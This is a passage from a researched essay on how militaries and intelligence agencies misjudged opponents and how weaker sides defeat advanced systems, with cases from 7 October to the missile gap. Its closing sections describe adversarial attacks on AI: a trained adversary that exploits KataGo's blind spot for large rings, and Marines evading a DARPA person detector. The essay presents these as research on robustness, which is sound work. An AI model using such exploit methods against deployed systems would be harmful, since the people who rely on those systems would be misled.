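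Israeli leaders believed that Hamas did not want a war, because it was deterred and preferred to govern Gaza and improve its economy. They also believed that it could not mount a big ground attack. The general staff saw Hamas's roughly 15,000 rockets as the main threat and devoted most of its intelligence effort to them. Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Gaza, had prepared for, at worst, several dozen attackers crossing the border at six to eight points.

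Israel also had a copy of Hamas's plan. Military intelligence found an early version in 2018 and a detailed one in 2022, and named it Jericho Wall. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* describes testimony about how the plan was handled, given to a committee led by a retired general, Roni Numa, whose remit excludes the political leadership. Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described forces that Hamas hoped to build one day, even though Hamas was holding exercises to practise capturing Israeli communities. The operations directorate discussed it twice in 2022. That November, Southern Command gave it one page in a document of about 60 pages, under the word "raid". Some officers who read the plan in the year before the attack did not know that its core was five years old, and the chief of staff heard of it only afterwards.

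Only two or three junior officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the attack. One of them, a sergeant known as V, warned her superiors repeatedly, and a lieutenant colonel replied that it "sounds imaginary to me". Hanauer and Connell (2024) quote the exchange in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for an American defence research institute. They put most of the blame on leaders, who had moved intelligence resources from Gaza to Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank and would not question their assumptions. They also argue that a rigid hierarchy made officers quick to dismiss the women who served as analysts and border sentries.

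On the morning of 7 October, some 5,500 attackers came through 114 breaches in the fence under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones, according to the army's findings in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. They disabled the barrier's sensors with cheap drones, killed more than 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel National News reported that the army had assumed Hamas could send about 70 men across the border, which was too low by a factor of nearly 80. The captured plan had given a figure of 4,000.

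A committee under another retired general, Sami Turgeman, reviewed 25 of the army's own inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* reports that the committee concluded the surprise did not come from a lack of information. According to Ynet, the committee rated only nine of the inquiries as reliable, 11 as partial and five as too poor to learn from. The inquiry into how the army formed its view of Hamas was among the partial ones, so the official explanation for the most important mistake is still incomplete.

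### Recurring causes

Advanced armed forces most often underestimate weaker opponents because they judge strength by counting equipment. Chelmsford's rifles and Israel's sensors worked as designed until the enemy went around the riflemen and shot out the sensors. Both commands had assessed their own technical capability accurately, but they assumed that it would translate into effectiveness in battle.

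Many of the bad estimates were also based on earlier fighting. Chelmsford relied on other colonial wars, and the Italians on the battle of Coatit. Israel's generals had fought Hamas several times, mostly over rocket fire, and planned for more of it. These beliefs were harder to dislodge than plain prejudice because they had evidence behind them. Contempt mattered too, most obviously in Malaya. Brooke-Popham had looked at Japanese soldiers across the Hong Kong border and doubted that they could form an intelligent fighting force. But it is difficult to tell afterwards whether contempt or outdated evidence caused a bad estimate, because an officer who despises an enemy sees no reason to look for newer evidence.

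Mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent thinks and plans as one's own side does, explains less than its reputation suggests. It fits Millennium Challenge, where Blue expected Red to replace one electronic network with another. It partly fits Gaza, where Israeli leaders thought that Hamas would not start a war that would wreck the territory it governed. Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who had written the attack plan, opposed carrying it out because he too expected Israel's response to destroy Gaza, and to bring Hamas down. His superiors removed him from his post. Israeli leaders therefore reasoned much as some in Hamas did, but they were wrong about which faction would prevail.

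A test against a compliant opponent produces false confidence even when nobody intends to cheat. The pilots in Malaya practised for an enemy who would fly badly. Israel's barrier had mostly faced riots, which Hamas used to study its defences. The standard remedy is a red team that argues the enemy's case, but this is also unreliable. Shortly before the attack, Southern Command set up red teams to challenge its assumptions about Hamas. At the end of September, they reported that Hamas's leader was acting pragmatically and did not want to escalate.

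Reports that contradicted expectations had too little effect in both Singapore and Israel, but for different reasons. Air headquarters in Singapore never examined the description of the Zero, though it might have done so with an intelligence section of its own. Israeli officers read Jericho Wall but did not believe it. More intelligence staff would not have helped much in Israel, because the people who did believe the warning lacked the rank to move troops.

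### How much of this is hindsight?

People who know how an event turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Cases of underestimated opponents are very prone to this hindsight bias because historians remember them as failures. No one holds an inquiry when a force underestimates its enemy and wins. At Coatit, for example, the Italians attacked an army five times their size and won easily.

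A better example is the Japanese invasion of Malaya. Its commander, General Yamashita, grossly underestimated the strength of the British forces, according to Forces News, and so planned a fast drive down the peninsula. The plan worked, and he said afterwards that he had won "because we took the enemy lightly". The two sides therefore underestimated each other. Measuring how much underestimation raises the risk of defeat would require pre-war estimates from many campaigns, chosen without regard to who won, and nobody seems to have assembled such a set.

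The other difficulty is that earlier warnings came to nothing. Israeli officers probably received many warnings of a major attack from Gaza before 2023, but there does not seem to be a public count of them or of how many were false. The head of Israel's security service warned the prime minister of war in 2023 but did not specify Gaza, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Hamas came close to carrying out its plan at least twice, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023, but held off. An analyst who had predicted those attacks would have been right about the danger but would have seemed wrong when no attack came. Israel had a similar experience before the 1973 war. It raised its readiness in the spring for an Egyptian attack that did not come, then waited too long to raise it again in October.

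A sensible officer might ignore good analysts because, when attacks are rare, most warnings can be false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack is coming in one week out of 200. The analysts give a warning in nine out of ten of those weeks and in one out of 20 of the others. Over 2,000 weeks, they will warn of nine real attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, so an officer who dismisses every warning will be right about 11 times out of 12.

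He may still be making a mistake, because the right response depends on how burdensome it is as well as on how likely the attack is. If one warning in 12 is real, a precaution that would prevent the harm is worth taking whenever its burden is less than a twelfth of that harm. Calling up the reserves after every warning would probably be too burdensome. Training pilots to face a good enemy is easily justified, and posting a few more companies on the border over a holiday weekend probably would be too. Ynet's sources thought that Southern Command might have asked for those companies if its commanders had known how long Hamas had been working on the plan.

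Even this standard benefits from hindsight, because it counts only the effort of the precaution that would have worked. Southern Command also had to consider rockets, tunnels, riots and kidnappings, and small precautions against every possible threat add up to a large burden. Chelmsford would have had to fortify a new camp every few days while chasing a much faster army. But his standing orders already told him to entrench, so somebody had weighed that effort before the campaign and decided it was worthwhile. Baratieri's case is harder to judge. He heeded the warnings for weeks, and attacked when his food was running out and his superiors were growing impatient. The Ethiopians were also short of food, and might have had to leave within days if he had waited.

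## How accurate were past estimates of a rival's technology?

Commanders seldom record their estimates of an enemy's strength in a form that can be checked later. Intelligence agencies do, because governments ask them for dates and quantities, and the true figures often come out years afterwards. The best-known cases are again the failures. The historian Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that American officials announced China's first nuclear test in 1964 a few weeks before it happened, and hardly anyone discusses that success. But the failures include both large overestimates and large underestimates, and the analysts' reasoning is now public for several of them.

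### The Soviet atomic bomb

In July 1948 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told President Truman that the Soviet Union would most probably complete its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. Its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date. The Soviets tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. CIA analysts had repeated the forecast five days earlier, and according to Burr (2009) they did so again on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test. The agency's director told Congress that the error was only a "few months". That was roughly true of the earliest date, but the most probable date was almost four years too late.

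US analysts' forecast of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became less accurate as they worked on it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946, with very little evidence, they gave a range of 1950 to 1953. Over the next two years they moved towards the later end, mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The United States and its allies controlled 97% of the world's known supply, including nearly all the ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore was sometimes only 1 or 2% uranium. The analysts estimated Soviet reserves from pre-war geological surveys and assumed that this amount limited the whole programme.

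Evidence against that ceiling soon arrived from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. An engineer at a chemical works there reported that it was making very pure calcium for the Soviets. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Nobody needed that much pure calcium except to extract uranium metal from ore, and shipping papers later confirmed that some of it was going to a uranium plant near Moscow. The analysts calculated that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Since the known reserves could not support a programme of that size, they concluded that the programme was going badly, but the Soviets had found more uranium in the Urals.

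The analysts also calculated a worst case in June 1947. They assumed that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942, and would now advance at the American pace. The Americans had taken about 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test, which put the first Soviet test in January 1950, a date the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". Steury thinks that American experience was a poor timetable for the Soviet programme, but it gave a much better date than the official forecast of 1953. The first Soviet reactor had started up in December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later. The worst case was only a few months late, because the analysts had placed the Soviets about half a year behind their real position. The official forecast also rested on the assumption that the Soviets would be much slower than the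 Americans, which made it years late.

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the American bomb, made an even less accurate estimate. In November 1945 he told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if they worked in secret. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes how Groves consulted executives from the companies that had built his plants. One DuPont official recalled an ammonia plant in Moscow where the mechanics had let the machinery "pound itself to death". Some of the others were less dismissive, including DuPont's president, who thought the Soviets could build a plant for bomb material in "at least four or five years" if they had the basic plans. Soviet spies did obtain a lot of information from the Manhattan Project, which Burr thinks saved the Soviets a year or two.

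Houghton calls Groves's mistake mirror-imaging, because Groves assumed the Soviets would have to do everything the way the Americans had. Gordin adds that people with less access to secrets often made better forecasts. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, for example, predicted in 1946 that another country could have a bomb in about five years. They were partly lucky. The shortages Groves expected did delay the Soviets, but Stalin could overcome them by stripping the civilian economy and seizing factories in Eastern Europe. Forecasters also rarely specified whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or a bomb that could reach America. Many said five years in 1945 and were still saying it in 1947 and 1949.

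The correction came after an American weather aircraft, flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September 1949, collected radioactive dust on its filters. Laboratories traced the dust to an atomic explosion. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the other 111. The armed forces had begun building the system in 1947, when their own analysts thought a test was years away. Without it, Stalin might have kept the test secret for some time, as he wanted to do to avoid provoking a faster American build-up. News of the test did help provoke one, as it was among the reasons for NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending.

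### Farm Hall

German physicists made a similar mistake about the Americans. In the summer of 1945 the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Bernstein and Cassidy write in *Bomb Apologetics* that the prisoners believed they were far ahead of the Allies in nuclear research. When they heard on 6 August that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist in the German programme, suggested that some "dilettante" had fooled the American government. Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of nuclear fission, said he had thought a bomb was another 20 years away. They accepted the news only after an official radio announcement that evening.

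Heisenberg had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was possible in principle but beyond Germany's means in wartime. The German physicist Klaus Gottstein writes that Heisenberg thought it was probably beyond the means of Germany's enemies too. Heisenberg had assumed that his own difficulties, many of them difficulties of scale, would also stop them. In the German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, one prisoner estimates that the Americans had used a hundred times as many people. Heisenberg says that in 1942 he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men.

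Heisenberg had also got the physics wrong. That evening he tried to work out for Hahn how much uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain a fast chain reaction, a bomb would need. Each atom that splits releases about two neutrons, which can split two more atoms, so it takes about 80 doublings to split the 10²⁴ or so atoms in a kilogram. Heisenberg imagined a neutron taking 80 steps of 6 cm each in random directions. A random walk of *n* steps covers a distance of about √*n* steps, so he concluded that the lump would need a radius of 6 × √80, or about 54 cm. He said it would weigh about a ton, but Bernstein and Cassidy point out that a lump that size would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry.

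The lump only has to be big enough for the neutrons to split new atoms faster than they escape through the surface. A radius of very roughly one step is enough for that, so the lump doesn't have to contain the whole walk. Heisenberg admitted to Hahn that he had never worked out the size, because he had never believed that anyone could separate pure uranium-235. A week later he gave his colleagues the outline of a proper calculation. Nobody in the German programme seems to have done one during the war, so its scientists had given up on the bomb without knowing how much material it required.

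The German physicists' own accounts of their earlier beliefs are unreliable. Heisenberg recalled on 6 August that about a year earlier the German Foreign Office had asked him whether the Americans could drop an atomic bomb on Dresden, and that he had answered no with "complete conviction". The next day he recalled telling an SS official in July 1944 that an American bomb was absolutely possible. The low estimate had also been convenient. Erich Bagge, another prisoner, thought that if Germany had spent ten billion marks on a bomb and failed, the physicists would have had their heads cut off. After Hiroshima some of the prisoners began to claim that they had not wanted to build a bomb. Bernstein and Cassidy reject this, partly because Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who led the discussions that produced the claim, had suggested a bomb fuel to the German army in 1940.

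On the night they learned of their mistake, Weizsäcker and a colleague decided that the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it needed four. Heisenberg was less sure of the estimate and said that the Soviets had good physicists who could build one too.

The Allies had overrated the Germans. They feared a German bomb until an intelligence mission called Alsos investigated the programme in 1944. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) concludes that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. The Allies knew how good the German physicists were and probably assumed from their talent that they had made progress. As late as 2005, Steury wrote that Heisenberg had been on the verge of building a bomb, a claim that is very hard to reconcile with the recordings.

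### The bomber gap

American estimates of Soviet weapons were often too high in the 1950s. In 1955 the Soviet air force showed its new long-range jet bomber, the Bison, at an air display in Moscow. Apparently the same ten aircraft flew past several times in different formations, and observers thought there were at least 20. Because some aircraft are always out of service, analysts inferred a total of up to 40. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* says that the ten were probably all the Bisons that existed. American analysts took the display as evidence of a crash programme and sharply raised their estimates of future production.

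US intelligence agencies also based their forecasts on what they thought the Soviets wanted. In a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment, they reasoned in March 1956 that Soviet leaders would have to rely mainly on aircraft to attack the United States, and would therefore build many long-range bombers. The agencies warned that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead, and said they could not be confident of their own figures for 1959. The warning turned out to be right, but the figures started the argument about a "bomber gap".

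The correction began with the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. Between 20 June and 10 July 1956, U-2s flew over nine Soviet bomber bases and photographed no Bison bombers, according to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*. The US Air Force had claimed that there were almost 100. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* says the photographs settled the matter, but *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* says that production estimates stayed much too high until the end of 1957. The delay is understandable, since photographs of the bases could not show how many bombers the factories were producing. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all.

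### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first artificial satellites. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020) examines American efforts to track Soviet missiles in these years, when US intelligence missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. A CIA paper that June presented the claim as fact. The US defence secretary had already told senators that the Soviets might lead by three to one in the early 1960s (*Time*, "What About the Missile Gap?").

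In August 1959 the CIA convened a panel of missile experts. They were right about the Soviet missile's weight and its 6,000-pound warhead, and fairly close on its thrust. They had expected another 20 to 30 Soviet test flights by July, but there had been only 15, so they concluded that the programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace. The agencies accepted this conclusion in their next estimates. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011) compares the number of launchers projected in the main estimate, which the agencies approved in February 1960, with the number analysts later established.

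| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force projection | Agencies' joint projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The joint projection ranged from what one missile factory could make to what two could make. The analysts had treated production capacity as production, much as someone might infer a country's AI models from its stock of chips. Because the Soviets were still testing the missile, the SS-6, the analysts assumed the factories would be busy. But the Soviet leadership had decided to put only a few SS-6s into service. As a result, the agencies that had judged the weapon so well overestimated the number of launchers in mid-1961 by a factor of at least 35.

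One piece of contrary evidence was that, by February 1960, American analysts had not identified a single operational ICBM launch site. They could reasonably blame poor coverage, because much of Siberia had not been photographed. They also had at most a dozen or so people working full time on locating the missiles. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, reported that the analysts could not work through all the material the agencies already held, but he doubted that doubling or tripling the staff would speed things up much in the next year or two.

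Politicians who had heard the earlier warnings were suspicious when the agencies became less alarmed. At a Senate hearing in January 1960, Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" for measuring the threat had changed. The new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, had said that analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. The change was sensible, but it looked like an excuse for a smaller budget, and the CIA's director faced hours of hostile questions.

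Satellites settled the argument over whether the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in missiles. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful Corona spy satellite reduced the uncertainty in August 1960, and that a mission in late 1961 proved that Siberia was not full of missiles. Until then, the public, alarmed by the supposed gap, was comparing one guess about future Soviet forces with the existing American plan. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the Soviet figures as reasonable but mistaken.

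Some people had doubted that the gap would matter even if it existed. The internal CIA memo *Some Animadversions Regarding the Matter of the 'Missile Gap'* argued that the alarmists were ignoring hard military facts and imagining a very unlikely international crisis. It also described the Soviets as unlikely to have 200 to 500 missiles on launchers by 1961 or 1962, citing the new joint estimate, but that estimate projected 250 to 350 by mid-1962.

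### The MiG-25

The West overestimated the quality of the MiG-25, a Soviet jet that NATO called the Foxbat, rather than its numbers. The evidence for what Western officials believed about the jet before 1976 is weaker than the evidence for what they believed about the missile gap. MiGFlug's *MiG-25 Foxbat*, an article by a company that sells jet flights, quotes US Air Force secretary Robert Seamans calling the jet probably the best interceptor in production. The article also says the Pentagon feared an agile titanium fighter that could fly at three times the speed of sound and outfight anything in NATO.

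On 6 September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, landed a MiG-25 in Japan and asked for asylum. American specialists had about three weeks to examine the aircraft, and Time's *Bonanza or Bust?* (1976) reported that they found it crude in many respects. 19FortyFive's *A Russian Pilot Defected with Mach 2.83 MiG-25 Foxbat Fighter* lists a mostly steel airframe, engines suited to short dashes, a powerful but primitive radar and poor agility. The Soviets had designed it to shoot down the B-70, a supersonic American bomber that never entered service.

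Seamans's remark may have been fair, since an interceptor needs to reach a bomber quickly, not win a dogfight. The mistake was to infer from the aircraft's speed that it would also be good at everything else. MiGFlug claims that the whole programme behind the F-15, the Air Force's next fighter, was a response to these imagined abilities. This is probably exaggerated, because the Air Force would have wanted a new fighter anyway, but a more frightening opponent made it easier to justify an expensive one. The Soviets had also spent heavily to counter an American threat that never materialised.

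The inspection had its own limits. Japan restricted American access and sent the aircraft back in 30 crates, according to the CIA's *Former Soviet Pilot Viktor Belenko's Knee Pad Notebook with Flight Data*. A 1976 document in the Ford Library's *Japan* file on the incident warned that some questions would go unanswered because answering them required laboratory work that nobody planned to do. Belenko had also brought an early version of the aircraft. An analyst who dismissed it as junk on that basis could have made the opposite mistake and underestimated it, since it was still dangerous to the bombers it was designed to intercept.

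### Institutional interest or missing data?

A common explanation for the high estimates is threat inflation, in which people exaggerate a danger because they benefit from it. The Air Force was the most obvious beneficiary of the missile gap. Its supporters wanted enough missiles to destroy the Soviet armed forces, so every extra Soviet missile justified more American ones, as Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* explained. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that the Air Force's projections were consistently higher than the other services', but that its motives are difficult to establish.

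The table allows a rough test of how much interest biased the estimates, because the agencies had much the same evidence but different interests. The Army and Navy, which had little reason to help the Air Force get more missiles, favoured the low end of the joint range. For mid-1961, the low end was 140 launchers and the Air Force's figure was 185, but the actual number was four, so removing the Air Force's influence would have corrected very little of the error. Interest could account for more of the mid-1963 error, when the Air Force projected seven times the true number and the low end of the joint range was nearly four times the true number.

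This comparison cannot reveal a bias that all the agencies shared. After Sputnik, none of them wanted to be responsible for another surprise, and the Senate hearing showed what could happen to officials who lowered an estimate. Still, the forecasts of the Soviet bomb are some evidence against the view that an agency's interests usually decide its estimates. Gordin says that the Air Force, whose aircraft would carry America's atomic bombs, tended to predict an early Soviet bomb, while the Navy tended to predict a late one. Yet in 1948 Air Force intelligence agreed to the CIA's forecast of a Soviet bomb in 1953.

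Missing data explains the size of the errors better, but it does not explain their direction. The Soviets hid their uranium mines in 1947 and their lack of missile bases in 1960, so analysts had to fill the gaps with assumptions. Many Americans had a low opinion of Soviet industry before 1949 and a much higher one after Sputnik. Soviet leaders boasted in both periods. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the atomic bomb had long ceased to be a secret, but the CIA moved its forecast of the first Soviet bomb to a later date. The CIA believed Khrushchev's later claim that the Soviets were mass-producing missiles, which was false.

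Analysts had measured and understood the Bitterfeld calcium, so missing data cannot excuse how they treated it. It implied a larger Soviet programme, but they rejected that conclusion because they trusted the geological surveys more. Threat inflation does not explain the rejection either, since a larger programme would have been a larger threat.

Self-interest played a larger part once the estimates left the agencies. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign, relying on the Air Force's figures instead of the lower ones that Eisenhower's officials gave him. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes a recorded conversation in which Kennedy, by then president, joked about the gap, calling it a myth and himself one of the "patriotic and misguided" men who had spread it. He then asked for someone to find out how the story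 had started.

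## How do weaker sides defeat advanced systems?

An advanced system works only under certain conditions. Its sensors may need a signal that the enemy can't easily fake, or its weapons may need an uninterrupted radio link. Designers have to assume that these conditions will hold in battle, even though the enemy will try to disrupt them. A weaker side can therefore beat the system without building anything as good, if it can work out which assumption matters most and has a cheap way to make it false.

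### False signals on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

From late 1967 the US Air Force used a sensor network called Igloo White to find trucks carrying North Vietnamese supplies through southern Laos. Aircraft dropped strings of battery-powered microphones and vibration detectors beside the roads, so that a passing convoy set off one after another. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where computers calculated the convoy's speed and direction. Strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Igloo White* (2004). Nalty's official Air Force history, *The War against Trucks* (2005), puts the cost of setting up the system at slightly over $2 billion, including laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft.

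The sensors detected noise and shaking from any source, so the North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail to set them off. They also hung buckets of urine in the trees to confuse devices that detected human sweat, and Nalty thinks they may have played recordings of truck engines. A North Vietnamese general said his men could tell an aircraft planting sensors from a bomber, because the sensor aircraft dived at a shallower angle and its load fell more slowly. They therefore knew roughly where a string of sensors was, and could use these decoys there, search for the sensors and destroy them, or drive around them.

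The U.S. Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons, more than 19,000 of them in 1970–71. Its own analysts estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating on the Ho Chi Minh Trail at any one time. If that estimate and the 1970–71 claim were both right, American aircraft hit the whole fleet between five and six times in under seven months. Mechanics could have repaired damaged trucks and sent them out to be hit again, so this isn't strictly impossible, but North Vietnam imported fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970.

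Senate staff reported in 1971 that most officials in Washington, even in the Air Force, discounted the claims by about 30%, while the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted them by 75%. For 1970–71, the smaller discount leaves about 13,000 trucks and the larger leaves fewer than 5,000. The Air & Space Forces Association calls the 75% discount arbitrary and cites the Air Force historian Eduard Mark, who found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam was importing. This match is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Nalty points out, truck orders rose in 1971, when North Vietnam was preparing a large offensive and would have wanted more trucks anyway.

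Deliberate deception probably explains only part of the overcount. Much of the bombing took place at night over forest, and crews could see flashes but not what they had hit. A senior Air Force general doubted anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck" with Commando Bolt, a type of night strike guided by sensor data.

Avoiding the sensors was at least as useful as fooling them. The Air Force could plant sensors only beside roads it knew about, and the road network may eventually have reached 12,000 miles. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery, many of which had come down the trail undetected. An analyst who investigated concluded that the sensors had not failed. They covered only the roads on American maps, but the Air Force had assumed they covered the whole network.

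North Vietnamese convoys also exploited the American timetable. Fighter-bombers returned to base late in the afternoon, when their ground crews changed shifts. The gunships that hunted trucks at night couldn't arrive until full dark, because anti-aircraft gunners would have seen them against the evening sky. The drivers needed no technology to use the hours in between.

The sensors tracked the enemy very well around the besieged Marine base at Khe Sanh in 1968, where the area to watch was small. But a Pentagon analyst estimated that more than two-thirds of the supplies sent south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail still reached the battlefield.

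### Decoys and an old radar in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to force its army out of Kosovo. For most of the campaign, pilots stayed above about 15,000 feet, out of reach of shoulder-fired missiles. From that height, a good decoy looks much like a real tank. Yugoslav troops built decoys from wood and plastic sheeting and hid their real tanks in forests, barns and villages. Because NATO had no army advancing on them, they seldom had to bring the tanks out.

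In June the Pentagon claimed that airstrikes had destroyed about 120 Yugoslav tanks. NATO reduced the figure to 93 after a review that September. *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (Barry and Thomas, Newsweek, 2000) reported that an Air Force team had searched the ground and found only 14. NATO counted 26 wrecks, and its commander, General Wesley Clark, argued that the Yugoslavs had towed others away. They had time, and wrecked tanks are worth salvaging, so 14 is probably too low, but towing seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 26 and 93.

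The decoys saved Yugoslav tanks, but Yugoslavia still lost control of Kosovo. President Slobodan Milošević agreed to withdraw in June, after NATO had turned to bombing bridges and power stations, which are much harder to hide, and Russia had stopped backing him.

On the fourth night of NATO's 1999 air campaign, a Yugoslav battery shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft with a type of missile the Soviet Union had introduced around 1961. The F-117's shape and coating reflect very little energy back to the short-wavelength radars that guide missiles, but they are less effective against long wavelengths. The battery's commander, Zoltán Dani, had an old long-wave search radar that could give him the aircraft's rough position. He switched on his guidance radar for only seconds at a time, so that NATO's radar-hunting missiles had little signal to follow, and he moved his battery often. NATO made its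 aircraft easier to target by sending them along similar routes on successive nights.

The F-117 shootdown was an exception. NATO lost only one other manned aircraft to enemy fire in about 38,000 sorties, and no other F-117s. Stealth had reduced the range at which radar could detect the F-117, as designed, but NATO mistakenly planned the flights as if radar could not detect the aircraft at any range.

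### Interception and jamming

In December 2009, The Wall Street Journal reported that Iraqi militants had recorded live video from American Predator drones using SkyGrabber, a $26 program for downloading films and music from satellite links. This worked because the Predator transmitted its video unencrypted. American troops had found the recordings on captured laptops. Officials had known about the weakness since the Bosnian war in the 1990s, but assumed that local fighters would not know how to exploit it.

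There was no evidence that the militants could steer the drones or that the recordings had caused a US operation to fail. But a fighter who can watch a drone's video can tell whether it has found him. By watching many hours of it, he can also learn what kinds of hiding places work.

Jamming can defeat advanced weapons that rely on satellite signals. A satellite-guided shell finds its position from radio signals that travel about 20,000 km and arrive extremely faint, so a modest transmitter on the ground can drown them out. The United States gave Ukraine satellite-guided Excalibur shells. Daniel Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, told Congress in 2024 that about 70% of them hit their targets at first but only 6% did after six weeks, once Russia had adapted its jammers. The Washington Post, which saw confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported a slower decline, to below 10% over months,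 after which Ukraine stopped using the shells.

A gun crew needs between one and two shells per hit at a 70% hit rate, but about 17 at 6%, and firing that many keeps the crew longer in a place where Russian guns can find it. Anyone who had judged the shell by its test results, or even by its first month in the war, would have overestimated its later hit rate by a factor of more than ten, although the shell itself had not changed.

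### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

The designers of a guided shell know that it needs a satellite signal, which an enemy can jam, but engineers often don't know what their machine learning model depends on. The model works well on new cases that resemble its training examples in the ways that matter, but nobody wrote down what those ways are.

The clearest demonstration comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations. When it searches about 4,000 positions per move, it is far stronger than any human. KataGo learned almost entirely by playing against itself.

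In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary began by playing at random. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo and not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could give the network any position but did not let the adversary use the network's internal parameters. They trained the adversary first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

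The first adversary used 0.13% of the computing that had gone into KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without searching. It won on something close to a technicality, by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

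So the researchers trained another adversary, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo searching about 4,000 positions per move. At ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game and collapsed just before it lost the ring, often only one move before.

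Human amateurs beat both adversaries easily. A ranking based on general strength would have put the ring adversary far below KataGo, even though it was beating KataGo. KataGo beats professionals, professionals would beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, but the adversary beats KataGo.

The most likely cause is KataGo's training. A program that plays only against itself faces opponents with the same blind spots, so if it misjudges rings, its opponent does too and fails to exploit the mistake. The pilots in Malaya had the same problem when they trained to meet a third-rate enemy. Researchers had also suspected the type of neural network, but a later Go program built on a different type also lost to ring attacks.

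Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the strategy to beat several more Go programs.

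In the experiment, the adversary could practise for as long as it needed against a perfect copy of a target that never changed. An army can seldom do that with an enemy's targeting software, unless the enemy uses a public model or the army recovers a working drone. But Pelrine's games suggest that a copy of a similar system may be enough. The unmodified adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other strong programs, whereas Pelrine understood the idea and could adapt it.

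### Marines and a cardboard box

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes an informal test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, spent six days training a detector to recognise people, using Marines walking around as examples. On the seventh day, they challenged eight Marines to reach the detector from 300 metres away without setting it off, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and another disguised himself as a tree with branches stripped from a fir.

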